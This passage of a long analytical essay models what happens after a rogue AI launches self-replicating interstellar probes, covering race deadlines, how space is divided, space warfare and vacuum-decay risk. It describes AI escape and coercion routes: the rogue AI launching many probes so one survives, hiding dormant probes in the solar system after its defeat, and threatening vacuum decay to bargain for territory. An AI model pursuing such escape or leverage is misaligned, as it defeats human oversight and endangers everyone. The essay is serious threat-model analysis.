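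Sandberg adds that this kind of competition can make it worthwhile to launch probes that will probably fail. An AI about to lose everything at home has even less reason to hold back. If it sends 100 probes to different stars, each with a 5% chance of working, and the aligned civilization independently heads off 90% of them, there is about a 39% chance that at least one working probe gets through. The probes could also be extremely small, since Sandberg considers payloads of less than a millionth of a gram.

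The launch might come after the AI's defeat. Ellery argues that alien probes 1 to 10 metres across could sit unnoticed in our solar system, and a rogue AI could hide a probe just as well. Vidal and colleagues report that even Ceres, the best-mapped body in the main asteroid belt, has been charted only to a resolution of about 400 metres. They add that equipment wears about ten times more slowly when dormant. A civilization with industry across the solar system could search far more thoroughly than we can today, but it couldn't be confident that no launch was still to come until it had finished searching.

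### The price of hurrying

A civilization that sees a launch may have nine years to send a pursuer and 49 to send probes everywhere. Deciding what those probes should do with the stars could take longer. The forum commenter who called the prize continuous also guessed that people will learn to build near-light-speed probes before they work out what to do with the cosmos. In a race, they would then have to launch probes with values they might have rejected after more thought. The race would also divert computing power from that thinking.

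Some of these mistakes could be permanent. Sandberg warns that nobody can enforce coordination across large distances, so bad ground rules set before settlers lose contact could lead to great waste. The study cites an argument that using resources too early, instead of saving them for the far future, can lose a factor of 10³⁰. The philosopher Caleb, whose book *The Case Against The Stars* came out in 2026, argues against any effectively irreversible expansion, including by von Neumann probes, until someone has demonstrated robust constraints that limit suffering. A rogue launch makes that position much harder to hold, because restraint by everyone else would no longer prevent expansion.

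Both deadlines would be easier to meet if the first probes had a narrow job. For the nine-year deadline, the civilization needs only a guard that can reach one star and stop one machine. For the 49-year deadline, it could send caretakers that occupy stars, use as few resources as possible and wait for instructions. A message takes a century to reach a star 100 light-years away, but that is short compared with the billions of years the decision would affect. Stone considers sending such updates from a central location and warns that this location would be a dangerous single point of failure. Caretakers that accept new orders might also accept forged ones, but their values could not be updated after launch if they refused all orders.

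The choice is harder if nobody knows whether a probe escaped. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one did and, if so, waiting would let its descendants take nearly all of the reachable universe. Waiting then loses about 1% of the reachable universe on average. Launching at once is the worse choice if haste adds more than about one percentage point to the chance that the civilization's own probes ruin everything they reach.

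## How space is divided once the rogue lineage holds another star

Suppose no pursuer arrives in time, and the rogue lineage has built its industry around another star and is launching new probes in every direction at full speed. The aligned civilization can still win part of the universe, because many destinations are closer to the Sun than to that star. The derivation below, and all figures in it without a named source, are this reference's own illustration.

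### A division by direction

The rogue probe flies s light-years at speed u, and the lineage then needs the build time τ before it can launch anything. Counted from the rogue launch, its expansion begins in year

T = s/u + τ.

The aligned civilization begins expanding from the Sun in year D. After that, both sides travel at the same speed v, and whoever reaches a place first keeps it. All speeds are fractions of the speed of light.

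Take a place that is r light-years from the Sun and r′ light-years from the rogue star. The aligned civilization arrives in year D + r/v and the rogue lineage in year T + r′/v, so the lineage is first wherever

r − r′ > v(T − D).

The left side is how much closer the place is to the rogue star than to the Sun. For places far beyond both, it depends only on direction. It is s light-years straight behind the rogue star, zero at right angles to it, and −s on the opposite side of the sky. In general it is s cos φ, where φ is the angle between the place and the rogue star as seen from the Sun. The lineage therefore gets every direction within an angle θ of its star, where

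cos θ = v(T − D)/s.

A cone that opens to an angle θ on each side of its axis covers a fraction ½(1 − cos θ) of the sky. The rogue share is therefore

½[1 − v(T − D)/s].

Results below 0 are set to 0, and those above 1 are set to 1, to give the share. The table uses a star 10 light-years away, Sandberg's 40-year build time, and a later speed of 90% of light speed for both sides.

| Speed of the first probe | Onward launches begin (T) | Share is zero up to year | Share is half in year | Share is total from year |
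|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51 | 40 | 51 | 62 |
| 50% | 60 | 49 | 60 | 71 |
| 10% | 140 | 129 | 140 | 151 |
| 1% | 1,040 | 1,029 | 1,040 | 1,051 |

A share of zero means that the lineage keeps only its one star, and a share of 100% means that the aligned civilization keeps only the solar system. In the first row, the aligned civilization would lose 22% of the sky with a launch in year 45 and about two thirds with a launch in year 55. With a launch in year 60, it would get only a tenth of the sky, a cone extending 37 degrees in every direction from the point opposite the rogue star.

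### Why the change takes two decades

Starting 10 light-years closer to a destination saves a probe about 11 years at 90% of light speed, and neither side can gain more than that from its position. If the aligned civilization starts to expand more than 11 years before the lineage does, it arrives first even at places directly behind the rogue star. If it starts more than 11 years after the lineage, it arrives second even in the direction opposite the rogue star. The loss therefore goes from none to total over a 22-year range of start times, or 2s/v for stars a distance s apart and probes travelling at speed v.

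Within this window, each side loses 4.5% of the sky to the other for every year it delays. A lone civilization loses only about one part in 5 billion of what it could reach for every year it waits.

The length of the window depends on the star's distance. It lasts nine years for Alpha Centauri, 4.2 light-years away, and 222 years for a star 100 light-years away. But if the first probe already flies at the later speed v, the window always opens in year τ, whichever star the AI chose, because a more distant star adds the same travel time for the probe and the aligned civilization.

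The first probe's speed affects only when the window opens, because its descendants fly at v regardless. A slow first hop can still delay the lineage considerably. If the probe flies at 10% of light speed, the aligned civilization has 129 years before it forfeits more than one star, about four times as long as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate it would take to disassemble Mercury. The civilization doesn't need to notice the launch to benefit from this delay, as long as it was going to expand by then anyway. A civilization that planned to think for a thousand years before sending anything would lose almost everything to the same slow probe.

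### The same geometry between aliens

Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how two alien civilizations would divide space if they started hundreds of millions of light-years apart. The border between them is a hyperboloid, a curved surface that approaches a cone with distance. For domains much larger than the gap between their starting points, Olson's volume formula gives the later starter a fraction ½(1 − A/C) of the space, where 2C is the gap and 2A is how far the first civilization has spread when the second one starts. Substituting s for the gap and v(T − D) for the spread gives the share formula above.

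Olson's main case is a civilization that starts expanding when it first sees its rival's expansion begin. With a nearby rogue star, the aligned civilization waits for the light of the first onward launches and leaves in year T + s. It then gets only ½(1 − v) of what it could have reached, which is 25% at half the speed of light and 5% at 90%.

Faster engines for everyone can therefore leave the late side worse off. Waiting for visible proof is a bad policy at any speed, but it is worst when travel is fast. Reachable volume grows as v³, so the late side gets ½v³(1 − v) of the volume that light can reach. This share peaks at about 5% when v is 75% of light speed and falls to half a percent at 99%. Olson finds nearly the same turning point for aliens at cosmological distances.

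### If one side is faster

If one side's probes stay faster, the slower side's cone closes and its territory is limited to a finite region. Suppose both sides start to expand in year 51, which would give each of them half the sky at equal speeds, but the aligned civilization's probes fly at 90.1% of light speed and the lineage's at 90%. The lineage's lead is greatest directly behind its star, at 11 years, and the faster probes make that up within about 9,000 light-years. The lineage is therefore confined to a pocket of the Milky Way, and the aligned civilization gets everything beyond it. If the lineage had the faster probes, the aligned civilization would be the one confined to a pocket.

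This still seems true when growth is irregular. Häggström and Pemantle's *First passage percolation and a model for competing spatial growth* models two rivals on a grid, each spreading to neighbouring points at random moments but at a steady average rate. Once a rival occupies a point, it keeps it permanently. The paper suggests the model might describe bacteria colonies or political empires. In *No coexistence in the two-type Richardson model*, Amir, Elboim and Kozma (2026) prove that two rivals with different rates cannot both grow forever on a flat grid, because one eventually surrounds the other.

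The faster side usually wins, though *First passage percolation and competition models* (2010) points out that a slower one can win if it happens to surround its rival early. The enclosure has to be nearly complete. In the proof by Amir and colleagues, the faster side escapes through any gap much wider than roughly the fourth root of the elapsed time, or on the order of ten grid points after 10,000 steps.

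The theorem is not quite complete for three-dimensional space. Amir and colleagues report an earlier result that rules out lasting coexistence in any dimension for all but a countable set of speed ratios. Three dimensions are harder to analyze because a growing region can send out several branches that split and merge, whereas on a plane it can escape through only one corridor at a time.

If the two rates are equal, both rivals can survive. *Coexistence in two-type first-passage percolation models* proves that joint survival has a positive probability from any two starting points, and argues informally that a rival is harder to surround the further away it starts. On a flat grid, Amir and colleagues expect one of two equal rivals to end up with roughly a pizza slice and the other with the rest. The slice is the flat counterpart of the cone, but its size is random. Luck would similarly affect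 how space is divided between two stars. A ten-year refinery breakdown at the rogue lineage's first star shifts the rogue share by 45 percentage points, while the same breakdown a million years later affects one settlement among billions.

### Too few probes to enclose the star

On the grid, nobody can jump over occupied points, so a ring of them contains whatever is inside. In space, probes can fly past an occupied star without stopping, so containing a rogue star means getting first to every star its probes could reach. The number of those stars grows with the cube of the probes' range. At Sandberg's density of stars, it is about 130 within 20 light-years and 17,000 within 100. If the probes can cross to other galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg expect, a shell of occupied stars cannot contain them.

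In that case, every target that the aligned civilization skips or fails to reach is open to the lineage, even if the aligned fleet left decades earlier. Let F be the share from the formula and c the fraction of targets where at least one aligned probe arrives and survives. If the lineage's own probes never fail, its share is

F + (1 − F)(1 − c).

At 99% of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg's 40 probes per galaxy give a 73% chance that at least one survives the trip to the most distant galaxies. Suppose the aligned civilization launches well before the deadline, so that F is zero, and both sides send 40 probes to each of those galaxies. The aligned fleet misses 27% of the galaxies, and the rogue lineage reaches 73% of the missed ones, so the lineage gets about 20% of these distant galaxies even though it was never ahead. If the aligned civilization sent 140 probes to each galaxy instead,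 the lineage's share would fall to about 1%.

If one of the aligned civilization's probes fails, the civilization can't count on replacing it from a neighbouring galaxy before the rogue lineage arrives. Neighbouring galaxies are often millions of light-years apart, so a replacement could take millions of years, while the lineage's probe may be only a decade or two behind the one that failed.

An aligned civilization could leave far larger gaps if it refused to build self-replicating machines and sent ordinary probes to stand guard. In simulations in *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009), four probes that cannot copy themselves take around 12 billion years to explore a quarter of the galaxy, and eight take about 3 billion. With 256 probes that carry 256 smaller ones each, exploration takes 40 to 60 million years. The paper suggests that such a large fleet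 might be preferable to replicating probes because it carries less risk. That is reasonable for a civilization with no rival, but against a lineage that could cross the Milky Way in a little over 100,000 years, the fleet could protect only the nearest stars.

### Several rogue colonies

An AI that launches ten probes instead of one may end up with ten colonies, each with its own cone. The rogue share is the part of the sky covered by at least one cone. For example, ten colonies might lie in random directions, each 10 light-years away and founded by a probe travelling at 90% of light speed. None of them would have a cone if the aligned civilization launched by year 40, so extra colonies don't bring that deadline forward. But if it launched in year 45, one colony would take 22% of the sky and ten would take about 92%. With enough colonies on all sides, the rogue lineage would take almost the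 whole sky as soon as the deadline passed.

Olson calls a civilization "trapped" if it runs into a rival's territory in every direction, and even two rivals can be enough to trap it. A civilization that starts when it first sees two rivals, both 3 billion light-years away and at right angles to each other in the sky, is trapped if everyone can travel faster than 76% of light speed. For two rogue stars near the Sun, also at right angles and with launches in the same year, the threshold is 71%.

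### Slower builders and shorter hops

Each extra year of building at the rogue star delays the whole window by a year and gives the aligned civilization that much more time. A build time of 1,000 years moves the first row of the table to years 1,000, 1,011 and 1,022.

The build time, τ, could plausibly be anything from a few decades to a millennium, so it is more useful to estimate how likely each outcome is. Suppose that τ lies between 10 and 1,000 years, with a value between 10 and 100 as likely as one between 100 and 1,000. The first probe flies at 90% of light speed to a star 10 light-years away, and the aligned civilization launches in year 100. The rogue share then averages about 47%, but the chance that it falls between zero and one is only about 5%, because the window of launch times that would split the territory is narrow compared with the uncertainty about when it opens. On the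 formula alone, the average reflects roughly equal chances of losing one star and losing nearly everything.

The table also applies only if both sides can send probes straight to distant targets. If dust or fuel forces them to stop every 10 light-years and build for 40 years each time, their fronts advance at only about 20% of light speed. Starting 10 light-years closer to a destination then saves one hop and one build, 51 years in all, and the window grows from 22 years to 102. It now opens in the year of the rogue launch for the 90% probe, and in year 89 instead of 129 for the 10% probe. An aligned civilization that can fly past nearby stars without refuelling therefore has about 40 years longer to respond than one that must stop at each of them.

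### Direct shots at distant galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg's fleets would fly straight to every reachable galaxy rather than advance star by star. The share formula still applies if each side launches its whole fleet at once, because the geometry depends only on two starting points and a speed. Kipping likewise treats a spherical front as a fair approximation of a dense enough set of aimed probes.

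But launching everything at once may be impossible. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) proposes sending 100 to 1,000 probes to each galaxy, each with about 50 tonnes of shielding and machinery. This would take up to trillions of launches over thousands of years, using launchers up to hundreds of times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The post recommends starting with the easier, nearer galaxies but says the order hardly matters over a few thousand years.

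In a race, the order in which each side launches to the galaxies matters a great deal. Suppose that each side needs 3,000 years to launch its fleet and that the aligned civilization starts a century earlier. If both follow the same order, the aligned civilization leaves first for every galaxy. But if the lineage knows or guesses that order, it can follow it in reverse and leave first for about 48% of the galaxies. If both orders are random, the lineage leaves first for about 47%. When the orders differ, a head start of two decades or even a century makes little difference because launching each fleet takes so much longer.

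A side with light probes can avoid this. Armstrong and Sandberg's fleets of 30-gram replicators would leave within hours, while their fleets of 500-tonne replicators would take about 750 to 11,400 years to launch. The minimum mass of a probe that can start an industry may therefore affect the outcome more than a few decades of response delay.

### Reaching a galaxy and filling it

So far we have assumed that the first probe to reach a galaxy claims all of it. Olson assumes the same, reasoning that self-replicating craft would fill a galaxy in less time than they take to cross the space between galaxies. This is reasonable for aliens who start hundreds of millions of light-years apart. Their fronts usually reach a given galaxy millions of years apart, so the first to arrive has time to fill it, and they share only the occasional galaxy on their border.

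Two expansions from neighbouring stars are different. While the formula gives a share between zero and one, their arrival times at any galaxy differ by at most 22 years. Filling a galaxy takes far longer than that:

- At almost the speed of light, probes from the centre of a galaxy like ours need 50,000 years to reach its edge.
- At a tenth of that speed, they need 500,000 years, according to *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024), if building takes little time.
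- *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* allows from a few million to tens of millions of years to take over a whole galaxy and build up its industry.

The post *Relativistic Colonization* illustrates what can happen in the meantime. A lone probe sets off for a distant galaxy at 99% of light speed and does nothing on the way. Ten thousand years later, a second probe follows at the same speed, but it gathers material and copies itself during the flight, so a swarm arrives across the whole galaxy at once. By then, the lone probe's descendants have spread only part of the way across the galaxy, which is 100,000 light-years wide, so the second probe's swarm gets most of the stars.

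The post gives the lone probe a lead of 20,000 years on arrival, but a probe that leaves 10,000 years earlier at the same speed arrives only 10,000 years earlier. Correcting this strengthens the post's argument, because the lone probe's descendants then hold about 4% of the disc's area instead of 16% if the swarm meets the galaxy face-on. If the swarm arrives edge-on, they hold about 28%, because their own probes can stay ahead of it all the way to the far side.

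Copying in flight is the doubtful assumption, since a probe has to accelerate any material it gathers to its own speed. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a side can get much the same effect by sending many ordinary probes to different parts of a galaxy. The 1,000 probes per galaxy that *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* suggests as insurance against accidents would do this if most of them survived and landed far apart. The typical star would then be well under 2,000 light-years from a landing site. A rival that landed a single probe a century earlier would end up with around a thousandth of the galaxy.

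If both sides scatter their landings, a short lead gives very little advantage. The next table assumes a flat galaxy 100,000 light-years across, 1,000 random landing sites for each side, equal build times, and onward probes that fly at almost the speed of light.

| Lead of the earlier side | Earlier side's share of the galaxy | Later side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 51% | 49% |
| 100 years | 54% | 46% |
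| 1,000 years | 84% | 16% |
| 2,000 years | 97% | 3% |

Having more landings can easily outweigh a lead of this size. If the earlier side has 100 sites and a century's lead, and the later side has 1,000 sites, the later side still gets about 90% of the space.

Such short leads may not survive the journey. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* describes probes that brake against thin gas over hundreds to thousands of light-years. Braking over 1,000 light-years adds hundreds of years to a trip, so a difference of a few percent in two probes' braking would cancel a 22-year lead. The post also explains that a probe sent 10 billion light-years leaves with information that is 10 billion years old. Its makers can aim only at a region where they expect matter to be, and the probe must choose its own landing site on the way in.

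The side that lands first in a galaxy can't easily keep the other out. If a rogue probe lands 50,000 light-years from the nearest aligned settlement, light from the landing takes 50,000 years to reach that settlement, and by then the rogue lineage may hold a large part of the galaxy.

The share formula works for individual stars, and within the Milky Way both sides could aim at every star. Sending one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 5-kilogram antimatter probes to each of 100 billion stars takes as much energy as the Sun emits in about 14 minutes. Reaching all of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe would take as much as the Sun emits in around 2.7 million years. A civilization that can turn matter completely into energy, as Sandberg assumes, could supply that much sooner, but one that runs on starlight could not. Most distant galaxies would therefore receive a limited number of probes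 from each side and end up shared.

The deadlines are then much less sharp for most of the reachable universe. An aligned civilization that launches just in time and reaches every galaxy 20 years before the rogue lineage could still lose nearly half of most galaxies if the lineage lands as many probes. A civilization that misses the window by a century could still get nearly half.

### When the share is near zero, near one or in between

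The rogue share is near zero if the probe fails, if aligned probes reach the rogue star and prevent its first onward launches, or if the aligned civilization keeps even a slight speed advantage over cosmic distances. Without that advantage, a lead of a few decades is enough only if the first arrival somehow secures a whole galaxy. Otherwise the aligned civilization needs a lead of a thousand years or more and a great many landings. It could have that lead if the rogue probe flew at 1% of light speed to a star 10 light-years away. If the aligned fleet then landed 10,000 probes in each galaxy, the rogue share would be less than 2%.

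The rogue lineage's share would be near one only if it had the same advantages over the aligned civilization. The lineage might find a faster engine, or the aligned civilization might wait thousands of years, land a hundred times fewer probes, or decide never to leave the solar system. A delay of several decades is enough for a near-total loss only if whoever first reaches a galaxy keeps all of it, or if the lineage can stop later probes from leaving the Sun's neighbourhood.

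In-between shares are the normal result once galaxies can be shared, although the share formula makes them look like a rare accident. They require both sides to travel at the same maximum speed, start within a few centuries of each other, keep what they settle, and want as much as they can get. The last condition could fail, since Armstrong and colleagues expect competing groups to choose either a mass expansion or a fast exodus, and a lineage that only wanted to escape would take very little. If the rogue lineage does want as much as it can get, its share of the distant galaxies is roughly its fraction of all the probes that land in them, so with equal fleets each side would get about half.

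## If territory can be conquered or destroyed

A stable division of space assumes that first claims hold, as they would if holding territory required far fewer resources than conquering it. If attack requires fewer resources than defense, the rogue share can still change after the race to settle ends, and it will move towards zero or one depending on which side fights better. A rogue lineage might also be able to destroy territory it could never conquer. Because the rogue share includes only what the lineage keeps, it could stay close to zero while the aligned civilization lost everything.

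### Burning what an invader wants

Sandberg's scorched-earth argument for secure claims depends on how much the owner can burn in time. Suppose that a territory is worth V, an invasion costs C, and the owner burns a fraction b of the territory before losing control. The invader's net gain is

(1 − b)V − C,

which is negative only if b is greater than 1 − C/V. If the invasion costs 1% of what the territory is worth, the owner has to burn more than 99% of it. (This figure, and those below that have no named source, are calculated here.)

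Burning a star takes time. To turn a Sun-like star entirely into radiation within 1,000 years, its owner would have to make it shine about 15 billion times as brightly as the Sun. The mature civilizations in Sandberg's study could perhaps do this, but a young colony surely couldn't.

The threat of scorched earth also would not deter an aligned civilization from attacking the rogue lineage's first star, because the civilization would gladly let that star burn out to protect the other 10²² or so. Scorched earth may therefore protect large holdings from greedy neighbours, but it does little to protect a lone rogue colony.

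### Attacking a galaxy from outside

In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) makes a fuller case that space warfare mostly favours defenders. Millidge imagines a war between equally powerful civilizations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each civilization controls its whole galaxy, uses all of the galaxy's energy, and has nothing left to invent.

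Either side could surround its stars with collectors and use them to power lasers. Millidge estimates that the combined beam could deliver about 10³⁵ watts to a spot a few hundred kilometres across. The defender would get no warning, because nothing travels faster than the beam. At that power, the Earth would turn to vapour in about two milliseconds. (Millidge gives ten microseconds, which is too short for the energy that holds the Earth together.)

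The beam would be hard to aim, because an attacker in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam needs another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict the paths of stars and planets, but not of a habitat that changes course at random. Millidge therefore expects a cautious civilization to extract the hydrogen from its stars and live in billions of wandering habitats that use it as fusion fuel. An attacker who couldn't find them would have to sweep the whole galaxy. Delivering a billion joules to every square metre, enough to vaporize nearly two centimetres of steel, would take about 220 million years for a single sweep of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across.

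Projectiles moving at close to light speed can carry sensors and steer towards their targets, but the light from their launch arrives first. At 90% of light speed, a projectile from Andromeda gives the defender up to 280,000 years of warning. Instead of destroying it, the defender can use lasers to damage its sensors and push it slightly off course, after which it will almost certainly fly through empty space forever.

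Invasion ships have to brake, which Millidge expects to take thousands of years in full view of the defender. They must then build industry in a galaxy where someone else already owns the raw material. Millidge thinks these ships would probably be small self-replicating probes, useful only after a long bombardment had wrecked the defender's sensors.

Millidge concludes that conquering a galaxy would use more resources than it gained, so even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would make more of them by staying at home. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who presented the essay in 2026, infers that a settlement phase of a few million years will determine almost all of the long-run division of the universe. If that is right, the rogue launch's share stops changing once the galaxies are full.

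### Do the objections matter?

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique of the essay, objects that laser beams spread out. Over a distance L, light of wavelength λ from an aperture of width D spreads to a spot with a radius of

1.22λL/D.

Millidge describes apertures thousands of kilometres wide. At a wavelength of one micrometre, a beam from a 5,000-kilometre aperture in Andromeda would spread to a radius of nearly six million kilometres, far more than Millidge's few hundred. But the critique overstates the required aperture, putting it at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres when its own formula gives about 10¹¹ metres for a spot 300 kilometres in radius. That is less than the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and a civilization with a galaxy's worth of material could plausibly build it. In any case, beam spreading hinders a distant attacker more than a defender firing at short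 range.

The critique also disputes that deflecting a projectile takes little energy, and estimates that pushing a million-tonne one aside takes about 10²⁰ joules. But at 90% of light speed, that projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender still uses around a millionth of the energy the attacker does. The critique accepts that Millidge's conclusion is probably right.

Its more serious objection is that Millidge assumes equal rivals, but defence dominance is a matter of degree. If defending takes a hundredth of the resources that attacking does, a defender can hold out against a rival with 50 times its resources, but perhaps not against one with 1,000 times as much. A lineage that held half the universe would then be safe, while one that held a few stars could lose them to an aligned civilization willing to spend the resources.

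Millidge also sets aside wormholes, time travel and travel faster than light, and accepts that "all bets are off" if any of them is possible. Excluding them is a reasonable way to get an answer, but nobody can rule them out by studying known weapons. Jordan Stone used to argue that a more powerful weapon always turns up eventually, but now thinks that fundamental physics favours defence.

### Neighbouring stars and shared galaxies

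The essay's biggest limitation here is that it compares mature civilizations in separate galaxies. Millidge expects attack and defence to be "much more finely balanced" between neighbouring star systems, or when two factions share a galaxy, with the defender keeping only a small advantage. A rogue launch would create both situations, because the two sides would start a few light-years apart and reach most galaxies within decades of each other.

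| | Attack from Andromeda | Attack from a star 10 light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| Time between seeing a target and hitting it with a laser | 5 million years | 20 years |
| How far a habitat can stray in that time at 1 kilometre per second | 17 light-years | 4 AU |
| Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | 280,000 years | 13 months |
| Aperture needed for a spot 300 kilometres in radius | 96 million kilometres | 380 kilometres |

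An attacker who could put the Sun's whole output into a beam would endanger even a wandering habitat 10 light-years away. The beam would need about five weeks to deliver a billion joules per square metre to every place the habitat could have gone.

A young colony is easier to hit because its factories are on planets and asteroids with predictable orbits. Suppose the aligned civilization has enclosed the Sun and can put a sixth of its output into a beam, the fraction that reaches the launchers in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. The beam could vaporize a planet the size of Mercury around the rogue star in about eight hours. A lineage with an equally bright star could vaporize the Earth in about six weeks, and would kill everyone on it much sooner. Wiblin similarly says that humanity today is most vulnerable while it depends on one planet.

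The side that encloses its star first may therefore be able to disarm the other. In the earlier example, a probe flies at half the speed of light to a star 10 light-years away and builds for 40 years, so the lineage finishes its swarm in year 60. A beam from the Sun has to leave by year 50 to arrive in time. If enclosing the Sun takes 31 years, the civilization has to start by about year 19. A successful strike by the civilization could hold the rogue share near zero, but the share could end up near one if the lineage strikes first.

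A beam alone might not be enough. If a 30-gram replicator can rebuild everything, the attacker has to destroy every spare copy, including any hidden in the cold outer parts of the system. A strike from home would give probes time to arrive and search for them.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg similarly thinks that war may be easy at some distances and hard at others. He worries less about explosions than about computer viruses and persuasive ideas. This concern applies more to a rogue lineage than to aliens, since an AI built on Earth would know a lot about its rivals' software. Millidge leaves cyberwar out of the analysis but expects it to favour defenders in the long run, as cryptography does.

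Fighting in shared galaxies would probably increase whatever advantage one side already had. Suppose, for instance, one side eventually wins all of each galaxy, with a probability proportional to the square of the territory it starts with. A side that settled 84% of each galaxy would then win about 97% of them, but one that settled 51% would win only 52%. The squaring is arbitrary, but any rule that disproportionately favours the larger side would push the rogue share further from one half.

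### A danger that spreads by itself

Destruction could matter more than conquest if a weapon kept spreading after someone set it off. The clearest candidate is vacuum decay. In quantum field theory, a vacuum is a state with no particles, and more than one such state may exist. *Destroying the universe* explains that ours could be a "false" vacuum, which is stable against small disturbances but has more energy than another possible state. A high energy barrier between the two would make decay exponentially rare.

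If vacuum decay happened somewhere, a bubble of the new vacuum would grow at almost the speed of light. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* reports that matter as we know it could not exist inside the bubble, and that physicists consider decay by chance extremely unlikely. A rogue lineage might try to trigger decay deliberately.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone argued in 2025 that dangers like this threaten a civilization of any size. Spreading out protects people from asteroids, but it also creates more places where someone could start a disaster that reaches everyone. One hostile colony would be enough, however little it held. Stone gave personal guesses for ten such dangers, including these four:

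| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Hostile artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |

These numbers are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Stone used 10% as a default for most of the speculative physics and noted that a conservative figure would be closer to 1%. The 80% figure for superintelligence depends largely on the assumption that attack beats defence, which Stone now doubts.

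The 50% for vacuum decay draws on a survey of experts in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025). A commenter on Stone's post pointed out that this figure concerned whether decay is possible in principle, and that the experts thought it much less likely that technology could cause it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics permit. The commenter answered that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms of matter. The commenter seems right, since triggering vacuum decay might likewise require concentrating more energy in one place than anyone can.

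### From possible to almost certain

Stone's next step is that even a tiny risk becomes a near certainty if enough actors run it for long enough. If each of N settlements has a chance p of starting the disaster in any century, the chance that at least one does so within T centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

Ord gave an example in a comment on the post. If a million settled planets each have a one-in-a-million chance per century of destroying everything, the chance that at least one does so within a century is 63%.

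The formula is correct, but it assumes that p stays above some fixed minimum and that each settlement's risk is independent. The laws of physics are the same for every settlement, so if they forbid artificial vacuum decay, p is zero for everyone forever. Someone who thinks artificial vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being possible should never put the long-run chance of disaster above 50%, no matter how many settlements there are.

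The risk could also fall over time. If it starts at 1% per century for the whole civilization and halves every century, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%. Ord notes that surviving indefinitely requires a steady reduction of this kind, which would be very hard for a civilization that kept adding independent settlements.

If the settlements of a rogue lineage all inherit the same goals, either most of them want to trigger vacuum decay or almost none do, so a billion colonies do not add a billion independent chances of malice. Each new laboratory does add some risk of an accident, but so do the aligned civilization's laboratories, unless monitors on its probes prevent dangerous experiments. If both sides had equally many settlements and were equally careless, the rogue lineage would double the risk of an accident.

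If somebody was almost certain to destroy everything anyway, the aligned civilization had little long-term future to lose, which limits how much of the disaster we can blame on the rogue launch. Stone's argument is most worrying if the aligned civilization could keep its own risk of destroying everything close to zero and the rogue lineage would not.

### How much protection expansion gives

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg calls vacuum decay "only a local problem", because the expansion of space would eventually carry some places out of the bubble's reach. By his study's estimate, galaxy clusters will not lose contact completely for about 100 billion years.

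A bubble that started near the Sun today would eventually cover the whole reachable universe, since it would spread at almost the speed of light. Probes that had already left would survive for a while in a thin shell ahead of it, as a commenter on Stone's post describes, but a head start alone wouldn't save them. If settlers left today at 90% of light speed, a bubble that started near the Sun at any time in the next 1.7 billion years would eventually destroy everything they settled. At half the speed of light, that period would be nearly 12 billion years.

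A bubble would leave many survivors only if it started later. One that started near the Sun ten billion years from now would destroy about a quarter of what the faster settlers would ever reach. Another commenter relayed a chatbot's estimate that two probes flying apart at 70% of light speed would lose contact after about 20 billion years. With the expansion rate behind Ord's 16.5 billion light-years, they would lose contact after about nine billion years if both stopped at that point. Either way, the separation would come far too late to protect anyone from a hostile colony founded this century.

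### Why the lineage might not use it

Most goals would give a rogue AI no reason to trigger vacuum decay, because the decay would destroy its own territory too. For example, a lineage that wanted to fill space with paperclips would destroy the paperclips it had already made.

An AI that wanted to prevent suffering at any cost might create the bubble anyway, as might a lineage that had used up its resources and had nothing left to protect. Stone considers the wish to end suffering across a galaxy the most likely motive. A lineage that didn't want a bubble could still threaten to create one. If the aligned civilization thought refusing carried a 1% chance of disaster, it might give up as much as 1% of its stars, so a lineage confined to one star could bargain for 10²⁰ of them. Giving in would encourage more threats. A firm policy of refusal might deter them, but the civilization would risk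 everything by relying on it.

The chance of a working doomsday weapon can therefore account for most of the expected loss, even if containment succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that physics allows vacuum decay, a 10% chance that the lineage could trigger it if so, and a 1% chance that it would want to. The expected loss is then 0.05% of the reachable universe, or about ten million galaxies, even if the lineage holds only one star.

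## From a share of space to a share of value

The harm from losing a given share of space to a rogue lineage depends on what the aligned civilization would have done with those resources and what the rogue lineage does with them instead. Figures below without a named source are illustrative calculations that use Ord's total of 20 billion galaxies.

### Is twice as much space twice as good?

The simplest view is that value is proportional to resources, so a second galaxy full of flourishing lives adds as much good as the first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasons this way in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he counts every unused star as a loss of lives that could have been lived. On this view, a 10% rogue share loses 10% of the value.

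It is hard to see why a happy life should count for less because other happy people live a billion light-years away. MacAskill (2025) also argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that even if the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, Earth's descendants can change the total only slightly because the universe is so large. Over such a small change, almost any smooth curve is close to a straight line, so the value they add is still roughly proportional to how much they control.

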